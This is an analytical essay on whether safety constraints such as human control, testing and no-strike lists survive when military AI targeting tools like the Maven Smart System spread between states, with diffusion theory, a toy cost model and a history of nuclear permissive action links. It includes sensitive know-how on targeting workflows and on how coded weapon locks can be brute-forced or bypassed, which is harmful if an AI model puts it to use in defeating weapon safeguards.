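# Do Safety Constraints Spread Along with Military AI?

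## AI targeting tools and the constraints around them

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and proposes options, such as targets or weapons, to human decision-makers. Armed forces use these systems to find targets, choose how to attack them and check the results. The best-documented one is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled software for intelligence, targeting and command, which runs on a platform from the data company Palantir. NATO bought a version in 2025, and other states are building similar tools or obtaining them elsewhere.

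Military technologies spread between states by sale, gift, copying or independent development, a process known as diffusion. The state that first fields a capability, the first user, often places limits on it. A state that takes up the capability later, an adopter, may copy those limits, change them or do without them. A state that receives the capability directly from a supplier, either a government or a company, has the same options.

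A safety constraint is any device, rule or practice that limits who may use a weapon or tool, when and how. The important ones for targeting software are human control, testing and targeting restraint. Human control means arrangements that give people enough information, time and authority to make or stop a decision to use force. A general who must approve every strike but sees only a pair of coordinates has too little information to exercise this control. The testing norm is that a force should show that a system works safely and lawfully before using it, and again after the system changes. Targeting restraint is a rule or procedure that forbids or limits attacks in order to spare civilians or friendly forces. The simplest form is the no-strike list, a register of places, such as hospitals and schools, that forces must not attack.

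### Decision support and autonomous weapons

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems, which help officers make choices, to the 1970s, when designers relied on intricate decision trees. A rule-based program gives the same output every time for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel level and speed. A machine-learning system instead extracts statistical patterns from large data sets, and people often struggle to trace how it got from an input to an output. A learned model that works well in July may also perform badly in the first snow, so an officer can't check it once and rely on it for years, as they could with a range formula.

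The software also varies in what it produces. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes between systems that describe (flagging a vehicle in an image), those that predict (forecasting where enemy troops will move) and those that recommend (nominating a target or a course of action), though one system can do all three.

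An autonomous weapon, by contrast, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. People still make a decision, but they make it beforehand and in general terms, for instance by fixing the types of target. With decision support, the user makes the particular decision to attack this vehicle now. This difference affects the risk of harm, as Blanchard and Bruun explain. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a farm truck for a rocket launcher, it can attack the truck at once. The same mistake by a decision-support system hurts nobody until a person accepts it and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore concentrate on limits that people set in advance (target type, area, duration) and on ways to stop the weapon. With decision support, preventing harm depends almost entirely on whether users can question, correct or disregard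 the system's output.

The boundary between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is less firm than the definitions suggest. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. A decision-support system whose users accept every proposal has nearly the same effect as an autonomous one, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the word "support" only because it is customary, and warn that some of these systems appear to diminish the human role. Yet the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out this gap in *AI Decision Support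 Systems*.

### One target on the Maven path

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 for the narrow task of recognizing objects in drone video, because American forces were filming far more than their analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. In Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson says the project's first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted a digital map on which a user could click a dot, take the coordinates and strike. The Maven Smart System grew out of that idea.

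Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher stops beside a warehouse at the edge of a town. A satellite photographs it, a drone films it, and a radio intercept places a rocket unit somewhere in the district. In an older headquarters, this information would sit in separate systems, and analysts might consult printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor has said that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven puts the feeds on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources say the number has since risen significantly.

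Computer-vision models, programs that learn to recognise objects in images, search the incoming pictures. When a model detects a launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. The map outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite imagery now see it with detections in minutes.

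The yellow box is a label that an analyst has to confirm or reject, and much more filtering follows. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how soldiers practised the whole sequence in exercises: they found possible targets, identified and located them, filtered out the unlawful ones, ranked the rest by priority and assigned them to firing units.

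If the launcher passes the filter, an algorithm proposes and ranks the available strike assets, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley has said that Maven also generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let an analyst ask questions in plain English and get proposals back. Manson reports that these models speed up the steps that allow a quick decision, but do not find the targets through computer vision.

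The user chooses an option, and the software sends the request up the chain of command for approval. Targets that a force regards as sensitive need a separate review. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps showed it could complete this review within two hours using its targeting software. Once the responsible commander approves, the order goes to the firing unit. Sensors monitor the strike, analysts judge the damage, and the system stores their assessment.

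Military doctrine has its own names for these stages. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes six phases of the joint targeting cycle: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, assignment of forces, execution and assessment. So far, AI has had little role in setting objectives, but it is used in most of the other phases.

### How much, how fast

The most-quoted figure about Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system with its contractors. Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. A hundredfold reduction in staff is remarkable even as a rough estimate. But the exercises ranged from simulations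 to live fire against practice targets, and the comparison measured how efficiently the cell worked, not how many mistakes it would make in a town full of civilians.

Army leaders wanted to go further and make one thousand decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. Twenty people splitting that work evenly would have 72 seconds for each decision. Manson has since said that the system's capacity was around 1,000 targets a day before large language models and is 5,000 with them. GZERO Media (2026) published these figures along with Manson's warning that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up.

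The number of users has grown just as quickly. CSIS cites more than 20,000 in May 2025. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a Pentagon official put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

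### Where each constraint takes hold

All the constraints apply to the launcher at some point between the first image and the damage report. Some are built into the software, others depend on the organisation using it, and most involve both.

| Step | Constraint | In the software | Outside the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use, and after each update | Testing | Performance data | Trials in exercises, evaluators, legal review |
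| Data feeds | Human control | Access rights by role and clearance | Decisions about who needs to see what |
| Detection | Testing | Means of disabling a failing model | Operators who notice that it is failing |
| Validation | Human control | Screen for confirming or rejecting a label | Number, training and time of the analysts |
| Validation | Targeting restraint | No-strike zones on the map | The no-strike list and the people who update it |
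| Ranking of options | Targeting restraint | Estimates of civilian harm, where a tool offers them | The estimation method and its approval thresholds |
| Approval and order | Human control | Workflow that routes the request | The commander's authority, time and willingness to refuse |
| Approval and order | Targeting restraint | Display of the relevant information | Rules of engagement, legal advice, the commander's judgement |
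| Assessment | Testing, targeting restraint | Stored damage reports | Investigation of errors and civilian harm |

This division matters when another force adopts the software. A blue outline around a school depends on an up-to-date list, so a school that opened last month may have no outline. The force that configures an approval workflow decides whether it requires consent from a colonel or a captain. An adopter could therefore install every function in the table's third column and still lack most of what is in the fourth.

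Targeting restraint depends most on that outer part. Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when and against whom its members may use force, and a commander can tighten or loosen them overnight without touching the software. Collateral damage estimation, a stepwise method for predicting civilian harm from a strike, also determines who must approve the strike. AI can help with the arithmetic, but the attacker must still judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, which would make the attack unlawful. Dorsey worries that a computed figure will replace that judgement. Legal advice may also be moving partly into software. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, notes reports that the Pentagon has used AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal.

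Human control has a similar weakness. An analyst can validate a detection on the same screen after ten minutes of study or ten seconds, and written standards seldom specify how much is enough. Several Western militaries ask for "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, wording that RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes as flexible. Human control also depends on skill. The U.S. Army held a week of instruction for future Maven trainers in February 2026, and the head of the training plan admitted that the system was reaching units so fast that training had to catch up. A Georgia Tech scholar and former intelligence officer attributes America's ability to use AI in war at all to decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled personnel, which do not come with the software.

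The Scarlet Dragon experience suggests that testing does not spread easily with software, because it depends on people who know what good performance looks like and can reach an engineer. The contractor MORSE Corporation ran continuous evaluation, and developers worked beside the soldiers in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback. When changing weather degraded an algorithm, soldiers noticed and went to the developers, who improved it. On other occasions, operators disabled algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. CSET has recommended that units also appoint responsible-AI officers to document system flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps.

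### Kept, adapted, nominal, dropped

One of four things can happen to a constraint on a tool when a force adopts that tool. The force has *kept* the constraint if it practises it as before. Approval by the chain of command is an example from the US Army. Probasco writes that when the 18th Airborne Corps moved from manual requests to Maven, the software sped up decisions within accepted doctrine and workflow. For any other army, doctrine alone would not prove that the constraint had been kept. Approval records would have to show that officers of the same rank as before made the decisions, had enough time and information to refuse, and sometimes did refuse.

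An *adapted* constraint changes form to fit a new tool or owner but keeps its purpose. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Cukor said. An army can test a batch of shells and then store it, but Maven had to be tested again in every development cycle. A revised procedure would be evidence of adaptation, and a record of faults it caught would be stronger evidence.

A *nominal* constraint exists only on paper. Blanchard and Bruun describe the risk that an operator whose consent the rules require may become a "passive approver" of the system's recommendations, but they don't attribute this to any particular army. Timestamps would help expose the problem by showing approvals made within seconds. Other signs would be very few rejections and one analyst reviewing hundreds of potential targets. A low rejection rate is ambiguous by itself, because a very accurate tool would produce one too.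 A better check would be to plant known errors among the proposals in an exercise and count how many the reviewers catch.

A force has *dropped* a constraint when it openly abandons the constraint or stops applying it. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude powered Maven's language functions, remove terms that the Pentagon had earlier accepted. The terms restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to replace them with "any lawful use". Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which required contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. CSIS could document the dispute because dropping a written limit tends to leave a trace, such as a deleted clause, a rescinded order or a closed office. The trace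 proves that the limit is gone, but showing that forces then do what it used to forbid requires separate evidence.

### Secrecy

That separate evidence is hard to get. Governments publish directives and declarations because they want allies, legislators and rivals to read them. Evidence of practice is in strike logs, rules of engagement and software settings, which forces have reason to keep secret because an enemy who knew exactly what a force will not hit, or how its software recognises a launcher, could use that knowledge to hide. Probasco leaves out details of how forces apply Maven because the system is in operational use. Nadibaidze and colleagues found the precise role of AI in a given use of force difficult to identify without privileged access, and Wood and colleagues had to extrapolate the likely uses of the more secret systems from public information. Chatham House's *The Iran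 war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says that the US military was reportedly using Maven for targeting information in the war with Iran, but that exactly how remained unclear.

Most public information about AI targeting tools comes from people with a reason to talk. CSIS pieced together its account of Maven from public demonstrations, Manson's interviews, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. Such material covers speed in detail but includes little about refusals, errors and aborted strikes. In a March 2026 statement that CSET quotes, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Outsiders cannot verify how long any of those humans looked at the screen.

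Bomb damage is easier to observe, and journalists and investigators have learned to examine it closely, but they can seldom tell from it why the damage happened. If the strike on the launcher destroys a clinic next door, the rubble will look the same whether a model mislabelled the building, someone failed to update the no-strike list, or a commander saw the blue outline and approved the attack anyway.

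## Why a weapon may be copied without its constraints

The main theories of military diffusion explain why states adopt weapons and ways of fighting. They were not developed to explain what happens to the limits on a weapon. But adopters also have to learn, staff and pay for constraints, so the theories yield predictions about them too. Where states keep their practice secret, these predictions at least suggest where to look.

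### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory, which holds that two requirements largely determine who adopts a military innovation. One is financial intensity, the resources an actor must mobilise to get the innovation. The other is organisational capital, the strength in doctrine, education and training that allows a force to change how it works. Rich states can afford expensive innovations, but they often struggle with those that require major organisational change.

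Horowitz's cases differ in how much money and reorganisation they require. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but need little reorganisation, as Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* notes, and even a crude one gives its owner enormous power. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both. After the Second World War, the ships spread further than the practice of carrier warfare, and a navy could own a carrier without being able to fight the way the US Navy did.

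Suicide bombing is at the other extreme. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz cites a cost of about $150 for a bomb. Adopting the tactic is much harder than buying the bomb, because a group has to change how it recruits and trains, and must find people willing to kill themselves. Established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never made these changes. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members by the mid-1990s, but Osama bin Laden sent commanders to Hezbollah to study its 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut. They returned with the know-how for the 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa. Much of that know-how was tacit, meaning that people can't fully write it down and mostly pass it on by working together.

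Horowitz needed a measure of organisational capital that did not depend on whether a group later adopted an innovation, or the theory would be circular. He considered how much an organisation experiments, how broadly it defines its main task, and how old it is. The US Army in Vietnam, for example, defined its task narrowly, as applying overwhelming firepower, and found counterinsurgency hard to learn. For states, Horowitz counts age from the last change of regime or the last major war the state lost, according to a *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies.

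A defence ministry can obtain targeting software with one contract. To review strikes properly, it also needs analysts who can estimate blast damage to nearby buildings, lawyers with the standing to object, and commanders who are used to hearing objections. These people take years to train. Review therefore needs far more organisational capital than the software does, so the theory implies that fewer adopters will manage it, even among those that want it. A coded lock needs very little organisational capital, because the manufacturer has already done the work.

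The armies that adopt military AI fastest could be among the least prepared to constrain it. A force rebuilt after a lost war may adopt the software quickly but have no legal branch to review its output, while an old, bureaucratic army may adopt it slowly but already have one.

Whether constraints spread with a weapon also depends on how the weapon spreads. Horowitz calls diffusion direct when one group trains another, as Hezbollah did with Hamas operatives after 1992, and indirect when a group copies what it has heard about, as Hamas did with the suicide vest of Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers. Constraints probably spread badly by the indirect route, because foreign officers can watch footage of a precise strike but have no footage of the strikes that lawyers stopped.

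### The dispute over suicide bombing

Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), challenged Horowitz's statistical test of the theory. Horowitz had studied 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which adopted suicide bombing, and found that younger groups were more likely to adopt it. Gilli and Gilli objected that the management research behind the theory is more about large firms than old ones, and that Horowitz had measured age badly. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, so a group that existed only in 1983 scored 23 and one that existed only in 2005 scored 1, although each had been active for a single year. Also, 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. These groups may have adopted suicide bombing because being young made them flexible, or their founders may have had suicide attacks in mind from the start.

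Their other objection matters most for constraints. Horowitz assumed that every terrorist group had an interest in the tactic, so he treated any group that did not use it as unable to do so. Gilli and Gilli argued that some groups had little reason to want it. They added a measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, reasoning that heavily protected targets make suicide attacks more attractive. With this measure included, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models.

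*Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli 2015) quotes Horowitz's January 2015 reply at length. He said that the critics had misread the theory, which draws on a wider body of management research, and that size was the wrong test. In his view, the core prediction was that groups founded before 1981, just before suicide bombing's debut, would be less likely to adopt it than later groups. He ran new tests that accounted for a group's last year of activity and excluded groups that had disbanded before 1987. He also criticized the measure of incentive, arguing that most suicide bombers strike stationary targets such as bases and police stations, which have little to do with tanks, and that the vehicle data stop in 2001, before the decade in which the tactic was most prominent.

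The critics answered that 76.7 percent of suicide attacks hit security or political targets, which are usually well protected. They also argued that the new tests still could not separate a young group's flexibility from the circumstances of its founding, and on this point they have the stronger argument. They admit that the vehicle count is a rough proxy, but a better one would not fix the original age measure.

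The dispute does little to weaken the broader claim about organisations. Gilli and Gilli accept that organisational factors affect military innovation in general, and in *The diffusion of drone warfare* they argue that adopters need both organisational and infrastructural support. But their objection applies fully to constraints. If an army buys a targeting tool and sets up no review of civilian harm, it may lack the lawyers or it may not want them. A supplier could remedy a lack of lawyers with training, but training would not make the army want them.

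### Borrowing and pruning

Adopters also change what they borrow. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Amitav Acharya uses the term localisation for the way local actors rework a foreign idea until it fits their own beliefs and practices. He took the concept from historians of Southeast Asia, who had found that the region's rulers sought out Indian ideas that strengthened their authority and institutions, above all kingship, and "pruned" the rest.

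Acharya tests the idea on ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which faced two foreign proposals in the 1990s. The first, "common security", came from Cold War Europe and called for states to manage security through a multilateral institution. Reworked as "cooperative security", it gave ASEAN a larger role, leading it to formalise security talks among its members and anchor a new institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. The second, "flexible engagement", would have loosened ASEAN's rule against interference in members' internal affairs, which the members valued. It failed, leaving only some weak policy instruments.

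*The Security Imaginary* (Pretorius, 2008) examines why armed forces around the world come to resemble one another and discusses Singapore's adoption of the American model of high-technology warfare. That model calls for decentralised command, in which subordinates use their own judgement and say when a superior is wrong. In 1992, a young Singaporean officer wrote that his colleagues were so conscious of hierarchy that constructive criticism from below was extremely rare, and that changing this would take much time and effort.

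A targeting procedure depends on the same habit. Suppose a foreign manual says that the commander approves each strike and that any analyst may halt it. In a hierarchical army, the first provision fits the existing chain of command, but the second lets a corporal overrule a general. Under localisation, the army would probably keep the first and drop the second. The procedure would still look like human control because a general would approve each strike, but the analyst, who is most likely to notice a mislabelled building, would have no power to stop the attack.

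Suppliers may not expect a weapon to be copied without its constraints. *Why the Afghan and Iraqi Armies Collapsed* observes that Americans who rebuilt partner armies treated fair trials under military law as natural, though the practice reflected liberal values that they were exporting. In *Moving the techno-science gap in Security Force Assistance*, Galbreath expects new technology to clash with the military culture of the forces that receive it.

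### Rules on paper

An adopter can also accept a rule in full and then ignore it in practice. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations set up offices, programmes and procedures because society expects them, whether or not these improve the work. Doing so brings legitimacy and resources, and protects the organisation against charges of negligence. But following the rules strictly often interferes with the work, so organisations let their daily activity differ from their formal structure, a practice called decoupling. They keep inspection vague and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

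Theo Farrell, a scholar of war, has applied this kind of sociology to armies. Pretorius places him among those who think armies become alike because their officers absorb a shared professional culture. Farrell studied the Irish army between 1921 and 1941. Many of its founders had fought Britain as guerrillas, but the new state copied the form of a conventional professional army without the means to fight as one, and Farrell described its defence planning as "suicidal". Officers who copy an organisation chart because respectable armies have one may copy a legal review for the same reason.

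Decoupling is the most likely source of the nominal constraint. Because of it, if people who want constraints to spread push for a rule to be adopted without checking how forces apply it, they will increase the number of rules on paper but may have no other effect.

### Three expectations

Together these theories support three different expectations about what will happen to constraints on AI targeting tools.

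Optimists expect the constraints to spread with the weapons because commanders want reliable tools that they can control. A commander whose software confuses a farm truck with a launcher wastes a missile, reveals a firing position and may kill friendly troops. A government also has reason to fear weapons that its own officers could use without permission. Neither concern depends on sympathy for enemy civilians or on foreign pressure. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps switched off failing algorithms because the algorithms were of no use to them. Realist theory offers some support too, since Kenneth Waltz, whom Pretorius quotes, expected states under threat to imitate the military methods "contrived by the country of greatest capability and ingenuity". If the most capable force tests its software and controls its officers, an imitator has reason to copy these habits as part of what makes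 that force capable. The argument is weaker for constraints that protect only people on the other side.

Pessimists expect the same competition to strip constraints away. A mobile launcher may leave its position in minutes. If one army reviews the target for two hours and its rival fires after five minutes, the careful army will keep hitting empty fields while its own launchers are destroyed. Its officers will then press for a shorter review, and each cut gives the rival a reason to make its own. Merely suspecting that a rival has dropped its review can create the same pressure, and secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel. This argument is strong for time-critical targets but much weaker for a bridge, which cannot move. Pretorius adds a reason for caution. Societies interpret threats rather than simply measure them, so two states in similar positions may feel very different pressure to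 hurry.

A third view is that whether a constraint is copied depends on whether the people who gain from it have power inside the adopting state. Horowitz notes that members of armed forces often resist changes that make their expertise less relevant, and Acharya finds that borrowers choose ideas that raise their own standing. A lock that keeps launch authority with the president has a powerful supporter. A legal review has one if the adopting state's lawyers are influential or its ministers fear a scandal. A no-strike list mostly benefits people in another country, who have no vote in the adopting state and little influence over its military. This view can explain why the same army keeps one constraint and drops another, which is hard to explain by reliability or speed alone. It is also the easiest view to misuse, since an analyst who knows the outcome can always find somebody who gained.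 To test it fairly, researchers would have to identify the winners and losers before the transfer, much as Horowitz had to measure organisations before adoption.

### A model of the choice

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to see. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers in arbitrary units.

Let B be the adopter's own benefit from a constraint, C the cost of keeping it, and R the cost of removing it. B includes fewer accidents, tighter command and a better reputation. C includes salaries, training and targets lost to delay. R includes engineering work and any penalty that the supplier or the law imposes. An adopter that keeps the constraint ends up with B − C, and one that removes it ends up with −R. Keeping it is at least as good when B − C ≥ −R, or

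B + R ≥ C.

| Constraint and situation | B | R | C | B + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in lock | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | Kept |
| Same lock, after technicians find an easy bypass | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Removed |
| Staff-heavy review in peacetime | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | Kept |
| Same review in a fast war | 4 | 0.5 | 7 | 4.5 | Removed |
| Same review in a fast war, with a supplier's penalty | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | Just kept |

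The adopter hardly values the lock but keeps it because it is difficult to remove. The permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, may fit this pattern. The review is worth four times as much to the adopter, yet it is more fragile because a commander can abolish it with one order. Commanders keep it in peacetime, when a delay does little harm, but drop it in the kind of war it was written for. A supplier could preserve the review by threatening to withhold software updates, which raises R, or by lending trained analysts, which lowers C.

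In these terms, optimists think B is usually large, while pessimists think rivalry raises C faster than anything else can compensate. On the third view, B and C have to be counted for the people who actually make the decision.

The inequality allows only two outcomes, so it leaves out the sham review, which exists only on paper. Suppose that half of the peacetime review's benefit, 2 units, comes from reputation, and that a sham keeps this half but takes 0.5 units to maintain. The sham is then worth 1.5, compared with 4 − 4 = 0 for the real review and −0.5 for open abolition, so the adopter does best with the sham. If an inspector had a 30 percent chance of exposing it and the penalty were 5, its average value would fall by 1.5 to 0, the same as the real review's.

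### Repeated transfers

Weapons often pass through several hands. Suppose that a first user sells a tool to an ally, the ally passes it to a partner, and the partner passes it to a third state. If each recipient keeps a constraint with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and nobody restores a constraint that an earlier recipient dropped, the probability that it survives all three transfers is

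0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 0.51. A fourth transfer lowers it to 0.41. A constraint that nearly everyone keeps can therefore have little better than an even chance of reaching the end of a short chain.

The result depends heavily on the three cases being independent. If a single fact settled all of them, such as whether anyone can break the lock, the constraint would survive in all three states or in none, and its chance of reaching the last state would still be 0.8. The result also depends on who supplies whom. If the first user sells directly to all three states, each has a 0.8 chance of keeping the constraint, whatever the other two do. A supplier can therefore prevent some of the loss by forbidding resale or handling every transfer itself.

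Nobody can measure the model's B, R and C in common units, least of all from outside. The model treats the adopter as a single decision-maker, though a minister may enjoy the reputation while a gunner bears the delay. It also ignores how constraints depend on one another. For example, an army that stops testing its software also weakens the check provided by the officer who has to approve the software's proposals. Harm to foreign civilians counts in the model only if somebody imposes consequences on the adopter for it. Finally, the model assumes that the adopter could keep the constraint with enough resources, but a force with no military lawyers cannot run a legal review next month, however much it spends.

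It also assumes a fixed supplier, though a buyer who dislikes one supplier's conditions may find another that imposes none. A state that builds the tool itself has no inherited constraint to remove, so R is zero. C then includes the work of designing the constraint, and B has to cover all of C.

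## Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States, which pioneered coded locks for nuclear weapons, turned down a Chinese request for them and later withheld them from Pakistan, whose arsenal many American experts considered unusually vulnerable to terrorists. Yet theories of diffusion suggest that a coded lock should be one of the easiest constraints to pass on.

### How the lock works

A permissive action link keeps a nuclear weapon's arming circuits from working until someone enters a code. Without the code, a crew can move, load and even drop the weapon, but cannot set off a nuclear explosion. The Kennedy administration ordered the locks for American weapons in NATO in June 1962 and gave the project the highest national priority in March 1963, according to the list of declassified papers in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

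Weapons in NATO countries were a particular worry because American troops guarded them but allied crews would have used many of them in a war. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, the guards release a weapon only after an order has reached the allied unit through NATO commanders and the guards through American commanders. The lock backs up this procedure, because allied soldiers who overpowered the guards would still lack the code.

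The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes an early electromechanical switch with a single four-digit code, and a version for aircraft with a controller in the cockpit. A later type allows arming with any of six six-digit codes. Some older weapons had only a five-digit mechanical combination lock. The 1975 date is the archive's and is probably too early, since the text mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977.

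A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities. Someone taking ten seconds per attempt could try them all in about 28 hours, so a lock with such a code protects a weapon only if guards recover it within about a day. Designers responded with longer codes and with locks that shut down after a few wrong tries. If a lock accepts any of six codes out of a million and allows five attempts, the chance of guessing correctly is about 5 × 6 / 1,000,000, or 0.003 percent.

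A thief with tools could try to wire around the switch instead of guessing the code. Later designs therefore put the lock deep inside the warhead, where nobody can reach it without taking the weapon apart. The Pentagon manual also describes sensors that detect tampering and disable critical components, and a command that lets the weapon's guardians disable it. However, the manual describes coded devices only as a way to "delay" unauthorised acts, not to rule them out.

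These improvements made the technology harder to share. An engineer can explain a switch on the outside of a weapon without discussing the weapon itself, but it is much harder to explain a lock built into the arming system without revealing how the warhead arms.

The United States also added locks to its nuclear weapons in stages. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for its Minuteman intercontinental missiles until it had a feasibility report, according to the archive's summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

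Nuclear weapons are also protected by a procedure called the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or perform a critical step alone, and each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A one-sentence description is enough for a state to adopt the rule without foreign help. But the rule's protection depends on how the two people are selected. If a disloyal colonel picks both, the rule offers no protection, whereas a lock still works as long as the colonel lacks the code.

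### Ding's argument

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied why the United States shared such technology with some rivals and not with others. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) uses archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases: the Soviet Union in 1961–63, China in 1990–99, Pakistan in 1998–2003 and Russia in 1994–2007. In all four, Americans had a selfish reason to help, because an accidental or unauthorised launch could have killed them too.

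Ding argues that how a safety technology spreads depends on its complexity. Foreign engineers can build a simple device, such as a coded switch, on their own once they hear that it is feasible and that the Americans find it worth having. A complex system depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to set a sensor so that it reacts to a drill but not to a bumpy road. Engineers will share such knowledge only if each side trusts the other not to steal secrets or plant a flaw. Ding argues that this trust grows out of repeated contact between scientists, and that complex safety technology does not spread without it. Unlike Horowitz, whose adoption-capacity theory concerns obstacles inside the recipient, Ding focuses on the relationship between the two sides.

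The Soviet case shows that rivals can share a simple safety idea even with little trust between them. The Kennedy administration wanted Moscow to know about the locks and build its own. John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed them in a public speech in December 1962, and Americans also conveyed the idea through academics and at a meeting with Soviet representatives. The two countries had just come close to nuclear war over Cuba, so they hardly trusted each other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about weapons.

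Thirty years later the same two nuclear establishments shared much more. In 1994 the American and Russian governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads, and Ding finds that complex methods spread from one country to the other in the years that followed. The scientists already knew one another by then. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together directly in 1992 and collaborated as peers. Each side could learn from the other, since the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715.

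The comparison between Moscow in 1962 and Moscow in 1994 is the best part of Ding's design, because much about the two countries' weapons programmes stayed the same. But other things had changed besides trust. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia was short of money, and the US government feared that warheads or plutonium would go missing. That alarm might have led Americans to share complex methods, and trust might have followed from the sharing. Separating the two explanations requires a case in which scientists got on well but governments were less alarmed, and China comes close.

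### China's request

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, became the first Western visitor to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts gave him free access to the base and asked for American help with permissive action links. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He thought the refusal was very short-sighted. The request suited the Chinese government's priorities. According to *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019), its first priority in nuclear command is strict control by its top leaders.

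Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried again with a 1994 white paper for the Energy Department. He and his colleagues concluded that China's designers had concentrated on reliability and left safety to operating procedures. The weapons apparently were not one-point safe, meaning that an accidental detonation of the explosive at a single point could produce a significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash. Chinese scientists were interested in collaborating on safety features inside the weapon, and Hecker recommended the collaboration.

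The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. An interagency group supervised every contact, and the American scientists lost touch with the weapon designers they had got to know. China did adopt methods of physical protection and accounting, which use alarms, barriers and bookkeeping to prevent the theft of plutonium and uranium. In June 1998, laboratories from both countries demonstrated an integrated system to Chinese officials and nuclear managers over a week in Beijing.

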